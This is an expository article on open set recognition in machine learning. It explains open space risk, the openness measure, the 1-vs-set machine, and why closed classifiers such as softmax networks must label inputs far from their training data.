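# Bounded and unbounded open space in recognition systems, and why a closed classifier cannot reject all unknown inputs

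## What does it mean for a classifier to meet an unknown class?

In machine learning, open set recognition is the task of assigning inputs from known classes to the right class and rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. An ordinary classifier doesn't reject inputs, so a network trained to name dishes will name a dish for any photograph. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user uploading a selfie. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of the task. Face recognition researchers had already worked on a version of it, because a face on camera may not belong to any enrolled person.

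### A raccoon among four labels

Suppose a classifier is trained on four animals: dog, cat, frog and bird. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and chooses a class from those numbers alone. Real lists are long (3,780 numbers per image in some of the experiments by Scheirer and colleagues), but this example uses only two, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The classifier uses these features to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class: $x_1$ for dog, $x_2$ for cat, $-x_1$ for frog and $-x_2$ for bird. It then applies the highest-score rule, returning the class with the largest logit.

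Now someone submits a photograph of a raccoon, and its features come out at (4, 3). The four logits are 4, 3, −4 and −3, so the answer is "dog". Most networks also attach a probability to the answer. They exponentiate every logit and divide by the sum of the exponentials, an operation called softmax:

$$S_c(x)=\frac{e^{l_c(x)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{l_{c'}(x)}}$$

where $l_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for input $x$. For the raccoon this gives 73% dog, 27% cat, and less than a tenth of a percent each for frog and bird. The largest of the four, 73%, is the softmax confidence.

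The numbers are invented, but no numbers could have produced the answer "none of these". The four probabilities must sum to one, with no fifth output for an unknown class, so the largest can never fall below 25%. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) observe in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that softmax, by construction, has no output for inputs from outside the known classes.

A label's decision region is the set of all feature points that receive that label. In the example, the dog region is the wedge where $x_1$ is larger than the absolute value of $x_2$, and the other three regions are the same wedge rotated by a quarter, a half and three quarters of a circle. Together the four wedges fill the plane, apart from ties on the borders, so the raccoon falls in one of them whatever its features are. *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) calls this the over-occupied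 space problem. The classifier divides the entire feature space among the known classes, which helps to tell those classes apart but leaves no room for anything else. A classifier that returns one of its trained labels for every input is a closed classifier. The dog wedge also has no outer edge, so it includes points arbitrarily far from any dog in the training set. These points are part of what the literature calls open space.

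Scheirer and colleagues illustrated the problem with nearly the same animals. They used a support vector machine to recognize dogs, with frogs and birds as counterexamples. This method separates two groups of examples with a plane placed as far as possible from both. The raccoon fell on the dog side because only dogs, frogs and birds had determined the plane's position.

### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

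A natural fix is to add a fifth label, "other", and fill it with photographs of horses, cars and empty lawns. Classes that developers collect for this purpose are called background classes, or known unknowns, while classes that nobody collected are called unknown unknowns.

Dhamija and colleagues put this in set notation. Let $\mathcal{Y}$ be the set of all possible class labels, which they take to be infinite, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be the finite set of classes that the system should identify. The set of all other classes, $\mathcal{U}=\mathcal{Y}\setminus\mathcal{C}$, is then also infinite. Training can draw on only a small part of $\mathcal{U}$, called the background $\mathcal{B}$. The system first encounters the remaining classes, $\mathcal{A}=\mathcal{U}\setminus\mathcal{B}$, when it is in use. A known class usually means a member of $\mathcal{C}$ with labelled training examples, and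 the unknown classes that make the task hard are the members of $\mathcal{A}$.

The fifth label helps to the extent that the collected "other" examples resemble the uncollected ones. Dhamija and colleagues tested this in a small experiment. They trained a network on the ten handwritten digits of MNIST, with handwritten letters as background, and then gave it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The network had just two features, so they could plot each character as a point. Most of the Devanagari characters landed in the background region, but many others overlapped with the digits. Some of these were near the origin, where probabilities are low anyway, while others were far out among the digits and received high probabilities as digits. A network with more features might well separate the scripts better, but this overlap occurred even though handwritten letters are about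 as good a stand-in for Devanagari as a developer could hope to have.

Scheirer and colleagues give two reasons why collecting more examples does not solve the problem. First, there is no useful model of the variety of possible negatives. They quote a line by Zhou and Huang, after Tolstoy: "All positive examples are alike; each negative example is negative in its own way." Second, even with a complete list of the negative classes, nobody could gather enough positive examples to balance the number of negatives required. The infinite label set in the formal definition is therefore partly a convenience, since collecting examples would be just as impractical with a few million classes, most of them rare.

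The main dataset in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) has 22,753 images from the Baltic Sea in 20 categories. Ten categories serve as known classes. The other ten represent unknown inputs that a net also brings up, both plankton the classifier has no label for and particles that are irrelevant to a plankton count.

The vocabulary varies between papers. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) adds "unknown known" classes, for which training supplies a description (stripes, hooves, a mane) but no example. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses "known unknowns" differently, for inputs on which a model cannot make a confident prediction, whether or not anyone collected such inputs beforehand.

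### The task and its two errors

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) start from training pairs of an input and a label from the set of known classes $\mathcal{C}$. In the closed setting, the test labels also come from $\mathcal{C}$. In the open setting, they come from $\mathcal{C}\cup\mathcal{U}$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of unknown classes, and the system has to return both a distribution over the known classes and a score that indicates whether the input belongs to any of them. *SmoothOperator* (October 2026) still uses the same definition. A rejection rule turns the score into a decision, most simply by comparing it with a threshold.

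Such a system can make two errors that a closed classifier cannot separate. It can accept an unknown, such as labeling a raccoon a dog, or reject a known, such as labeling a dog unknown. Like any classifier, it can also mistake a dog for a cat. A stricter rule that rejects more raccoons will usually reject more dogs too. Coverage is the share of inputs from known classes that the system accepts, so it falls as the system rejects more dogs.

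Accuracy alone hides this trade-off. Scheirer and colleagues imagine a recogniser that accepts 1 of 100 genuine examples and none of 100,000 negatives. Its accuracy is 99.9% even though its coverage is only 1%.

The score is one minus the softmax confidence, so higher means "more unknown". A test set contains photographs of three known animals, with scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and two unknown ones, both raccoons, with scores of 0.27 and 0.60. The photograph scoring 0.40 is of a blurred cat. A rule that rejects everything above 0.25 rejects both raccoons but also the cat, so coverage, the share of known animals accepted, is two thirds. Raising the threshold to 0.50 makes coverage complete, but the rule then accepts the raccoon scoring 0.27.

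Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare scores without first agreeing on a threshold. To draw the curve, they gradually lower the threshold and plot the share of unknowns rejected against the share of knowns rejected. Each known input adds a strip of equal width to the area, as high as the share of unknowns that score above that input. The area is therefore the chance that a randomly drawn unknown gets a more "unknown" score than a randomly drawn known, with ties counting half. In the example, the strips have heights 1, 1 and ½, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

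The person running the system cannot tell from an AUROC of 0.83 how many raccoons get through at the threshold she has set, or whether the accepted dogs are labelled "dog". Yang and colleagues list joint measures that cover both, such as the share of known inputs that the system classifies correctly when it lets through a fixed share of unknowns, say one in ten. All these figures depend on which unknowns the testers chose. Scheirer and colleagues concede that the "unknown" classes in any evaluation are known classes that the experimenters kept out of training.

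### Openness counts classes

How open a given problem is should depend on how much of the world the training set leaves out. Scheirer and colleagues proposed a formula for it:

$$\text{openness}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times|\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}|+|\text{target classes}|}}$$

The target classes are the ones the system should identify. The four-animal classifier has four training classes and four target classes. If the test adds raccoons, owls, horses and snakes, there are eight testing classes, and openness is $1-\sqrt{8/12}$, about 18%. If the test adds no classes, openness is zero and the problem is closed. The square root only makes openness rise more slowly, since without it the value would approach 100% after a modest number of extra classes. In the original experiments, openness ranged from 42% to 82%. Entering 88 testing classes and 88 target classes into the formula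 reproduces these values, with 30 training classes for the lower value and 3 for the upper.

Geng and colleagues spotted a defect in the formula. With 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, it gives $1-\sqrt{20/18}$, which is negative. They replace the number of target classes in the denominator with the number of training classes, which gives 11% for the same case. The two versions agree when a system has to identify every class it trained on.

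A more serious limit is that openness counts classes but doesn't measure how different the unknown classes are from the known ones. If four kinds of galaxy replaced the raccoons, owls, horses and snakes, openness would still be 18%, though a galaxy should be much easier to tell from a dog. Results on the standard image benchmarks suggest that openness is a poor measure of difficulty. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained the same type of network on each benchmark and used softmax confidence as the score. The openness values below come from applying the formula to the class counts that Vaze and colleagues give for these benchmarks.

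| Benchmark | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 6 | 4 | 13% | 0.918 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33% | 0.938 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 63% | 0.902 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57% | 0.798 |

The AUROC rises from the first row to the second, although openness more than doubles. TinyImageNet is less open than CIFAR+50, but its AUROC is ten points lower. Part of that gap must come from the known classes, because the network labelled 83.4% of known TinyImageNet images correctly, against about 97% on the other three. The four rows therefore cannot isolate the effect of openness, but they do show that openness alone predicts difficulty poorly. Vaze and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They chose two sets of 1,000 unknown classes for a classifier with 1,000 known classes, so openness was 18% for both. One set was close in meaning to the known classes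 and the other was further away. They found that the choice of unknown classes affected performance far more than openness did.

### Neighbouring tasks

Novelty detection only determines whether an input is new. Yang and colleagues show how close it is to open set recognition with a benchmark used for both tasks, in which a system trains on six of the ten MNIST digits and is tested on all ten. Novelty detection requires the system only to pick out the four missing digits, while open set recognition also requires it to tell the six known digits apart. A novelty detector doesn't need the labels "dog" and "cat", and could treat all four animals as a single known group. Classification with a reject option differs from both tasks because it rejects doubtful inputs, such as a blurred animal that could be a dog or a cat, but still assumes that every input belongs to a known class.

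The boundary between open set recognition and out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs that differ from the training data, is less settled. Yang and colleagues hold that in classification the two are mostly the same problem. Vaze and colleagues want to keep them apart, because a difference from the training data can be a change of conditions with no new class. Researchers call the arrival of new classes semantic shift and a change in how familiar classes look covariate shift. Wang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in the labels that go with the inputs, while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. That definition fits the raccoon badly, since a raccoon is a new kind of picture as well as a new label. The account by Yang and colleagues, in which a shift in the classes also shifts the inputs, seems better here.

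The distinction determines what counts as a mistake. A photograph of a dog at night may look unlike anything in a training set of daytime pictures, so an out-of-distribution detector that flags it is arguably correct. In open set recognition, the right answer is still "dog", and a system that rejects the photograph loses coverage.

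## What is open space, and when is the risk it carries bounded?

Open space is the part of the feature space that lies far from every known training example. To fix what "far" means, choose a radius $r$, draw a ball of that radius around each known training example $x_i$, and remove all the balls. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, write what remains as

$$\mathcal{O}=S_o-\bigcup_i B_r(x_i)$$

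where $B_r(x_i)$ is the ball around $x_i$, and $S_o$ is a much larger ball that contains all the training examples and sets an outer limit. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, traces the formula to an earlier paper on scores that fall with distance from the training data.

Suppose the four-animal classifier learned from one photograph per class, with features at (4, 0) for the dog, (0, 4) for the cat, (−4, 0) for the frog and (0, −4) for the bird. If $r$ is 1, open space is the plane minus the discs of radius 1 around these four points. The raccoon at (4, 3) is three units from the dog, the nearest training point, so it lies in open space. If $r$ is 3.5, the raccoon is outside open space, and accepting it as a dog no longer counts as open space risk. The definition does not specify $r$, so whoever applies it has to choose a value.

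Without the outer ball, open space is unbounded, because a finite training set fits inside some ball and every point more than $r$ beyond that ball is open space. Adding training data doesn't change this, since the set is still finite. Systems differ in their accepted open space, the part of open space that they label as some known class. It is bounded if it fits inside a ball of finite radius. The balls removed around the training points are together bounded, so accepted open space is bounded exactly when the whole accepted region is.

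*Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) calls the open space accepted as one class "positively labeled open space" and the open space accepted as any known class "known labeled open space". If the accepted region for each class is bounded, so is the accepted region for the whole system, because a finite number of bounded regions always fits inside one larger ball.

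*Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) also treats open space as infinite, but offers only what it calls an indirect bound. Its method trains a network to keep examples of known classes at least a chosen margin away from background examples, and represents each group by a typical point, or prototype. The margin only constrains places where there are examples. If an input is assigned to the nearer prototype by ordinary distance, the accepted region is everything on one side of a plane, so that region is unbounded.

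Open space can also be defined without the balls. Scheirer and colleagues considered defining it as everything outside the true region of the class, but set this aside as circular, since anyone who knew that region would already have solved the recognition problem. Mendes Júnior and colleagues, and Feng, Desai and colleagues (2024) in *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest*, define it as the region outside the "support" of the training samples, but this term is ambiguous. Taken literally, the support of a finite sample is just the sample points, so nearly every new photograph of a dog would lie in open space. If support instead means everywhere the underlying distribution has some density, and that distribution is a bell curve, there is no open space at all. The balls avoid both extremes, but their radius is arbitrary.

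### The ratio and its denominators

Open space risk measures how much of what a system accepts lies in open space. For a single class, let $f(x)$ be 1 where the system accepts an input as that class and 0 elsewhere. Scheirer and colleagues proposed the ratio

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f)=\frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Because $f$ is either 0 or 1, each integral is a volume, or an area when there are two features. The numerator is the accepted open space and the denominator is all accepted space inside the outer ball, so the ratio cannot exceed one. Bendale and Boult use the same ratio.

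The dog wedge takes up a quarter of the plane, so its area inside an outer disc of radius 10 is $25\pi$. The disc around the dog photograph covers $\pi$ of that, so the risk is 24/25, or 0.96. With an outer radius of 100, the risk is 0.9996. The risk approaches one as the outer disc grows, and the problem does not specify how large that disc should be.

Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and the Unknown*, credit many open set algorithms with provably bounding the risk from unknown classes. A bound on the 2013 ratio would mean little by itself, because even a system that accepts everything never exceeds one. A more demanding test drops the outer ball and divides by the accepted space near the data. It requires

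$$\frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{\bigcup_i B_r(x_i)} f(x)\,dx}\le B$$

for some finite bound $B$, where $\mathcal{O}$ now extends without limit. The dog wedge has infinite accepted open space and only $\pi$ of accepted space near the data, so no $B$ is large enough. If both versions used the same outer ball, they would carry the same information. A share of $R$ under the 2013 formula corresponds to $R/(1-R)$ when the divisor is accepted space near the data, so 0.96 becomes 24 and 0.9996 becomes 2,499. The gain from dropping the ball is that "close to one" turns into a plain yes-or-no question of whether the ratio is finite.

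Some surveys paraphrase the 2013 ratio more loosely. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues describe it as accepted open space relative to the "total measure space", and Geng and colleagues compare open space with the overall space. Both probably mean the original formula, but their wording changes the result. The first wording divides the dog's accepted open space by the whole disc of radius 10, which gives 0.24 instead of 0.96. The second gives a ratio that would not depend on the classifier. Feng and colleagues keep the original ratio, the fraction of accepted space that is open.

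Bendale and Boult let $f$ be a graded score that is positive wherever the system accepts. Read literally, their integrals weight each accepted point by its score, so a system that accepts everything can get a moderate value. For example, with one training example, two features and $r=1$, the score might be $e^{-\rho}$ at distance $\rho$ from the training example. This score is positive everywhere, so the system never rejects anything, yet the ratio over the whole plane is only $2/e$, about 0.74. Measuring the accepted region requires applying the threshold before integrating.

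### Why measure risk by volume?

Scheirer and colleagues use volume to measure risk, although real unknown inputs do not spread evenly over a feature space. They justify this with the Principle of Indifference, citing John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Under this principle, alternatives should be given equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. They argue that far from the training data there is no good basis for assigning a label, so every label, known or unknown, is equally likely at every point. The label "dog" is therefore as likely to be wrong at one point of open space as at any other.

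Getting from there to volume requires the inputs, as well as the labels, to be evenly spread. Inputs cannot be spread evenly over an infinite space, because any constant density above zero adds up to infinity instead of one. Scheirer and colleagues therefore work inside a finite ball, where probability can be proportional to volume. The labels have the same problem, because the formal set-up allows infinitely many classes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and equal probabilities over an infinite list cannot add up to one. With a large but finite number $N$ of labels, the argument works, and "dog" is wrong with probability $1-1/N$ throughout open space.

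Bertrand's paradox, from the nineteenth century, is the standard objection to the principle of indifference. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are spread evenly around the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is spread evenly, and 1/4 if its midpoint is spread evenly over the disc. Philosophers have not agreed on how to choose between these answers. Measuring open space by volume has the same weakness, because the volume changes with the choice of features.

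Even if the principle holds, it supports a different ratio from the one in the formula. If inputs were spread evenly over the outer ball, the chance that an input lands in accepted open space would be the size of that space divided by the size of the whole ball. The formula divides by the size of the accepted space instead, which gives the chance that an accepted input lies in open space. For the dog wedge at radius 10, these chances are 0.24 and 0.96. Both are substantial, so the choice of ratio hardly matters there, but it completely changes the conclusion about the method that Scheirer and colleagues later built.

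### From a half-space to a slab

A linear support vector machine accepts a half-space, everything on one side of a plane. Scheirer and colleagues worked out its risk using a simplified open space. They enclosed the training data in one ball of radius $r_y$, drew a larger ball of radius $r_o$ around the same centre, and treated the shell between the two as open space. A ball of radius $\rho$ in $d$ dimensions has volume $V_d\,\rho^d$, where $V_d$ depends only on $d$. If the plane passes through the centre, the half-space contains half of each ball, so the risk is

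$$1-\frac{\tfrac12 V_d\,r_y^d}{\tfrac12 V_d\,r_o^d}=1-\left(\frac{r_y}{r_o}\right)^d$$

When the outer ball is ten times as wide as the inner one, the risk is 0.99 in two dimensions and 0.999 in three. If the plane does not pass through the centre, the value changes, but it still tends to one as the outer ball grows.

The two halves cancel, as any other fraction would, so the ratio depends on how far the accepted region reaches but not on how wide it is. A narrow cone that starts at the centre and covers a thousandth of all directions has the same risk as a half-space, and so does a closed classifier that accepts everything. When there are many features, the ratio also quickly approaches 1 as the outer ball grows. With the 3,780 features per image of the original experiments, an outer ball only 0.1% wider than the inner one gives a risk of 0.98.

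Scheirer and colleagues designed the 1-vs-set machine to accept less than a half-space. It first trains an ordinary linear support vector machine, whose plane separates, say, dogs from frogs and birds. It then adds a parallel plane on the far side of the dogs, at the dog with the most extreme score. The machine accepts only inputs in the region between the planes, called a slab, so it now rejects a raccoon far behind the dogs.

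The machine next moves the two planes step by step, from the score of one training example to the next, to reduce the sum of the training error and a working measure of open space risk. Let $w$ be the width of the slab and $w^+$ the width needed to contain all the positive training examples. The core of the working measure is

$$\frac{w}{w^+}+\frac{w^+}{w}$$

The first term penalizes a wide slab and the second a narrow one. Their sum reaches its minimum of 2 when the slab is exactly as wide as the data require, and it is 2.5 at half or twice that width. Two more terms let the user give extra weight to the space next to each plane. After this search, two settings called pressures shift each plane a little further, into the gap before the next training example. If there is no next example, the plane shifts by a multiple of $w^+$. Scheirer and colleagues usually got better results in their experiments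 when they tightened the near plane and moved the far plane outwards.

They tested the machine on 88 object classes, with 30 positive and 435 negative images per class. At the highest openness, it wrongly accepted 8,129 fewer images than a linear support vector machine and 10,377 fewer than one with a radial basis function kernel, which allows curved boundaries. They then tested it on face verification with 12 enrolled people and 82 impostors. It did about as well as the ordinary binary classifiers when the test had no unknown faces, and significantly better when it did.

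The second plane helps, but it does not bound the accepted region. Geng and Chen (2018), in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition*, point out that the space for each known class is still infinite, so open space risk remains. The slab between the planes excludes inputs that lie too far behind the dogs, but it extends without limit to the sides.

Scheirer and colleagues nevertheless put the slab's shell risk at zero, relying on Lévy and Pellegrino's result that a slab of fixed thickness takes up a vanishing share of a ball as the ball grows. That result is correct, but it compares the slab with the whole ball, while Scheirer and colleagues' formula divides by accepted space. The volume of a thin slab near the centre grows roughly as $r_o^{\,d-1}$, so the formula gives a shell risk of about $1-(r_y/r_o)^{d-1}$. When $r_o = 10r_y$, this is 0.9 in two dimensions, and it tends to one as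 the outer ball grows. The half-space has the same formula with exponent $d$ instead of $d-1$.

The table shows this for the dog example, with the small discs of radius 1 in place of the shell. The slab is the strip where $x_1$ lies between 3 and 5, which is just wide enough to contain the disc around the dog photograph.

| Accepted open space divided by | Region | Outer radius 10 | Outer radius 100 | Limit as the outer ball grows |
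|---|---|---|---|---|
| all accepted space | wedge | 0.96 | 0.9996 | 1 |
| all accepted space | slab | 0.91 | 0.992 | 1 |
| the whole ball | wedge | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| the whole ball | slab | 0.11 | 0.013 | 0 |
| accepted space near the data | wedge | 24 | 2,499 | infinite |
| accepted space near the data | slab | 10.6 | 126 | infinite |

An input drawn uniformly from the disc of radius 100 has only about a 1% chance of landing in the open part of the slab, but 99% of the inputs that land in the slab are in open space. The 2013 paper's risk of 0 fits the indifference argument, but its published formula gives 1. Scheirer and colleagues were not satisfied with 0 either, because it is the same for every thin slab, so they built the working measure. They call the machine only a first step and propose moving to kernels with a bounded volume.

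### Bounded, finite and small

An accepted region can fit inside a ball, have finite volume, or take up a small share of a large ball. These properties are easy to confuse, and the slab has only the last. Its share of the ball approaches zero as the ball grows, but its volume is infinite and it extends arbitrarily far from the data.

A region can also have a finite volume without fitting in any ball. Suppose a system accepts the disc of radius 1 around the dog photograph, plus a spike that runs right forever from the disc's edge. The spike's thickness is $e^{-t}$ at distance $t$ from the edge, so its total area is 1. The ratio of accepted open space to accepted space near the data is then $1/\pi$, about 0.32. The system therefore satisfies even a strict bound of $B=1$ while accepting points arbitrarily far from the photograph.

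Conversely, a bounded region has finite volume, so its ratio is finite as long as the system accepts some space near the data. Mendes Júnior and colleagues rely on this when they bound the accepted region to ensure a "finite risk of the unknown". Geng and Chen describe an earlier method as accepting only sets with finite measure, which is a weaker property than boundedness, whereas Bendale and Boult's proofs yield compact regions, which are bounded. The difference matters mainly for proofs, since an unbounded spike thin enough to have finite volume would contain very few inputs.

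A bounded region can still fit the data loosely. A disc of radius 100 around the dog photograph is bounded, but if the dog were the only training example, the disc would contain 9,999 times as much accepted open space as accepted space near the data. With many features, even a tight rule gets an enormous ratio. Suppose a system accepts everything within $1.1r$ of its training examples, and the examples are far enough apart that the balls don't overlap. The ratio is $1.1^d-1$, which is 0.21 with two features, 1.6 with ten, and about $10^{156}$ with 3,780. A value of $B$ that leaves room for sensible generalization with ten features would forbid almost all of it with thousands. The 2013 ratio would be so close to one that nobody could use it to tell this tight rule from an unbounded half-space. In high dimensions, whether the ratio of open space to space near the data is finite is more informative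 than its value.

### Balancing the bound against training error

A system can remove open space risk entirely by rejecting every input. The accepted region is then empty, so it fits inside any ball and contains no open space. (Both ratios become zero divided by zero, which has to count as zero for this purpose.) Coverage is zero too, so the system is useless. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open set recognition as minimizing a sum,

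$$\underset{f}{\arg\min}\;\{\,R_{\mathcal{O}}(f)+\lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f)\,\}$$

where $R_{\mathcal{E}}$, the empirical risk, measures error on the training data and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets its weight.

Whether this sum rules out rejecting everything depends on how one measures the training error. In the main experiment with 88 object classes, each system trained on 70 positive images and 70 negative ones. Suppose the empirical risk is the share of these images that the system gets wrong. Rejecting everything gets all 70 positives wrong, for a total of $0.5\lambda_r$. A half-space that separates the two groups perfectly makes no training errors but has an open space risk of about 1. Rejecting everything therefore has the lower total whenever $\lambda_r$ is below about 2, and Scheirer and colleagues set it to 1.

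They avoid this outcome by using the inverse of the F-measure as the empirical risk. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of accepted inputs that are correct, and recall, the share of positive inputs that the system accepts. A system that accepts nothing has an F-measure of zero, so its empirical risk is infinite. They also allow hard limits on the errors among positive or negative training examples. For instance, a face verification system might have to keep false acceptances below a fixed rate. They note that such limits can leave no solution.

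These repairs still leave another trivial solution, a system that accepts only the points within $r$ of a positive training example. If no negative example lies that close, the system makes no training errors and accepts no open space, so no other system can score better. Restricting the allowed regions to slabs rules this solution out, but a method that can draw flexible boundaries can still produce it. Bendale and Boult warn that although their theorems guarantee a threshold at which open space risk is zero, the system may generalize very little or not at all at that threshold. With a small enough $r$, the system would accept the dog photographs it trained on and reject nearly every new dog photograph.

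## Why must a closed classifier accept inputs far from its training data?

A closed classifier assigns one of finitely many labels to every point in the feature space. Because the space is unbounded, finitely many bounded regions cannot cover it, so at least one label's region must extend arbitrarily far from the training data.

Suppose each of the $K$ labels had a bounded region. The region of class $k$ would then fit inside a ball of some finite radius $R_k$ around the origin. If $R$ is the largest of these radii, all the regions would fit inside the ball of radius $R$, and a point at distance $R+1$ from the origin would have no label. But a closed classifier labels every point, so at least one region must be unbounded.

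Nothing in this argument depends on how the classifier computes its answer. It applies to nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests, support vector machines and deep networks, all of which Mendes Júnior and colleagues list as designed for the closed setting. More training data doesn't help either, as long as the number of labels stays finite. (With infinitely many labels the proof would fail, because an endless supply of bounded tiles can cover a plane.)

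If a closed classifier has two classes and the region for one is bounded, the region for the other contains everything outside it. Suppose a classifier knows only frogs and dogs, which are equally common, and models each class as a round bell curve over two features. The frogs are centred at (−4, 0) with a standard deviation of 1, and the dogs at (4, 0) with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier picks whichever class has the higher density at the input. The frog region is a disc of radius 5.7 centred near (−6.7, 0), and the dog region is the rest of the plane. A photograph with features at (−20, 0) is 16 units from the centre of the frogs and 24 from the centre of the dogs, but the classifier labels it "dog". The wider bell curve falls off more slowly, so its density is higher than the narrower one's at all points far enough away, in every direction.

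Training doesn't correct this, because no training example lies in that region to be misclassified. Scheirer and colleagues note that open space often has no known point on its far side, so a margin can't be measured there. The classifier's output at (−20, 0) is a by-product of the formula it uses near the data.

### Which classes have unbounded regions?

The covering proof doesn't identify the unbounded classes. For linear scores there is an exact test. The last step of most networks computes each logit as $l_k(x)=w_k\cdot x+b_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$ and the number $b_k$ is its bias. Class $k$ wins at $x$ if

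$$(w_k-w_j)\cdot x+(b_k-b_j)>0\quad\text{for every rival } j.$$

Each inequality restricts $x$ to one side of a plane, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces, as Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) describe it in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*.

Moving a distance $t$ in direction $u$ from a point in class $k$'s region changes the class's lead over rival $j$ by $t\,(w_k-w_j)\cdot u$. If $(w_k-w_j)\cdot u$ is at least zero for every rival, class $k$ keeps its lead and its region contains the whole ray. If it is negative for any rival, that rival overtakes class $k$ at some finite distance. In the four-animal classifier, the dog keeps its lead over all three rivals along $u=(1,0)$, but the cat eventually overtakes it along $u=(0,1)$.

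Whether class $k$ has such a ray depends on where its weight vector $w_k$ lies in the convex hull of all the weight vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them. (In two dimensions, a rubber band stretched around pins traces the hull's outline.) If the class's region is non-empty, it is bounded exactly when $w_k$ lies strictly inside the hull.

Suppose $w_k$ is strictly inside the hull. In any direction $u$, at least one corner of the hull lies beyond $w_k$, so as an input moves along $u$, the score of the class at that corner eventually exceeds the score of class $k$. The region of class $k$ therefore contains no ray, and a convex region without a ray is bounded. Now suppose $w_k$ is on the surface of the hull, either at a corner or elsewhere. Some plane through $w_k$ then has all the weight vectors on one side or on the plane itself. An input in the region of class $k$ stays there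 as it moves along the perpendicular that points away from that side, so the region is unbounded.

This test doesn't depend on the biases. They move the borders between regions and determine whether a class with its weight vector inside the hull scores highest anywhere. The weight vectors of the four animals are the corners of a square, so all four regions are unbounded whatever the biases are.

If there are no biases, doubling every feature doubles every logit, so the same class still has the highest logit. Every non-empty region is therefore unbounded, and a class strictly inside the hull has no region. Grivas and colleagues credit Demeter and colleagues (2020) with proving that such a class can never have the highest probability.

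### A nearest-mean example

A nearest-mean classifier computes the mean of each class's training examples and gives an input the label of the closest mean. It is a linear classifier, because the closest mean $m_k$ is the one with the highest value of $m_k\cdot x-\tfrac12\lVert m_k\rVert^2$. The means are its weight vectors, so the hull test applies to them directly.

Four class means at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) give each class one quadrant of the plane, which is unbounded. A fifth mean added at the origin lies inside the square formed by the other four. Its score is zero everywhere, while the other scores are $\pm x_1\pm x_2-1$. The fifth class therefore has the highest score only where the other four are all negative, which is the diamond $|x_1|+|x_2|<1$, with area 2. This removes a triangle of area ½ from each of the other regions, but they still extend to infinity, so an input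 at (400, 300) gets the same label as before.

Sliding the fifth mean to the right shows that a bounded region can still extend arbitrarily far. With the mean at (0.9, 0), its region extends right to $x_1=5.95$. At (0.99, 0), it extends to $x_1=51$. At (1, 0), the mean lies on the edge of the square, and the region becomes a strip of height 1 that extends right without limit.

The correspondence also works in reverse. For any linear classifier,

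$$\lVert x-w_k\rVert^2-\left(\lVert w_k\rVert^2+2b_k\right)=\lVert x\rVert^2-2\,l_k(x),$$

and $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the same for every class. The class with the highest logit is therefore the one with the closest weight vector, after each class gets a fixed head start of $\lVert w_k\rVert^2+2b_k$. Geometers call this partition of space a power diagram. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) defines its cells by inequalities of the same form as those above, and *A balanced k-means algorithm for weighted point sets* (2013) notes that these diagrams arise in machine learning as multiclass classifiers.

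### More features than classes

Bounded regions need many classes in few dimensions, but most classifiers have few classes and many dimensions. Points are affinely independent if none of them lies in the flat space through the others, as with three points not on a line or four points not in a plane. When the weight vectors are affinely independent, each is a corner of their convex hull, so every class has an unbounded region. One would normally expect this of a linear classifier with 88 classes and 3,780 features.

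The conclusion holds even if some of the weight vectors line up. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) gives a short proof that fewer than $d+1$ linear inequalities cannot enclose a point in $d$ dimensions. If the boundary planes of $d$ inequalities meet in a single point, moving directly away from that point from inside the region increases all the leads in proportion. Otherwise, some direction is parallel to all the planes, and moving along it leaves every lead unchanged. With $K$ classes, each region is defined by $K-1$ inequalities, so every non-empty region is unbounded when $K \le d+1$.

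Language models have far more classes than features, because each token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary is a class. Grivas and colleagues cite translation models with about 30,000 tokens and 1,024 features, so many weight vectors could lie inside the hull. They searched 150 public models for tokens that could not score highest for any feature vector, and found some in 13, all translation models. Most of these tokens were rare or garbled.

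Having more classes than features makes bounded regions possible, but it doesn't make them common. Four of the translation models had no biases and no unreachable tokens, so by the doubling argument, every token in them has an unbounded region. With many dimensions, nearly all randomly scattered points lie on the surface of their convex hull. Grivas and colleagues report that with 10,000 classes and random weights, they would not expect any unreachable classes beyond about 30 features.

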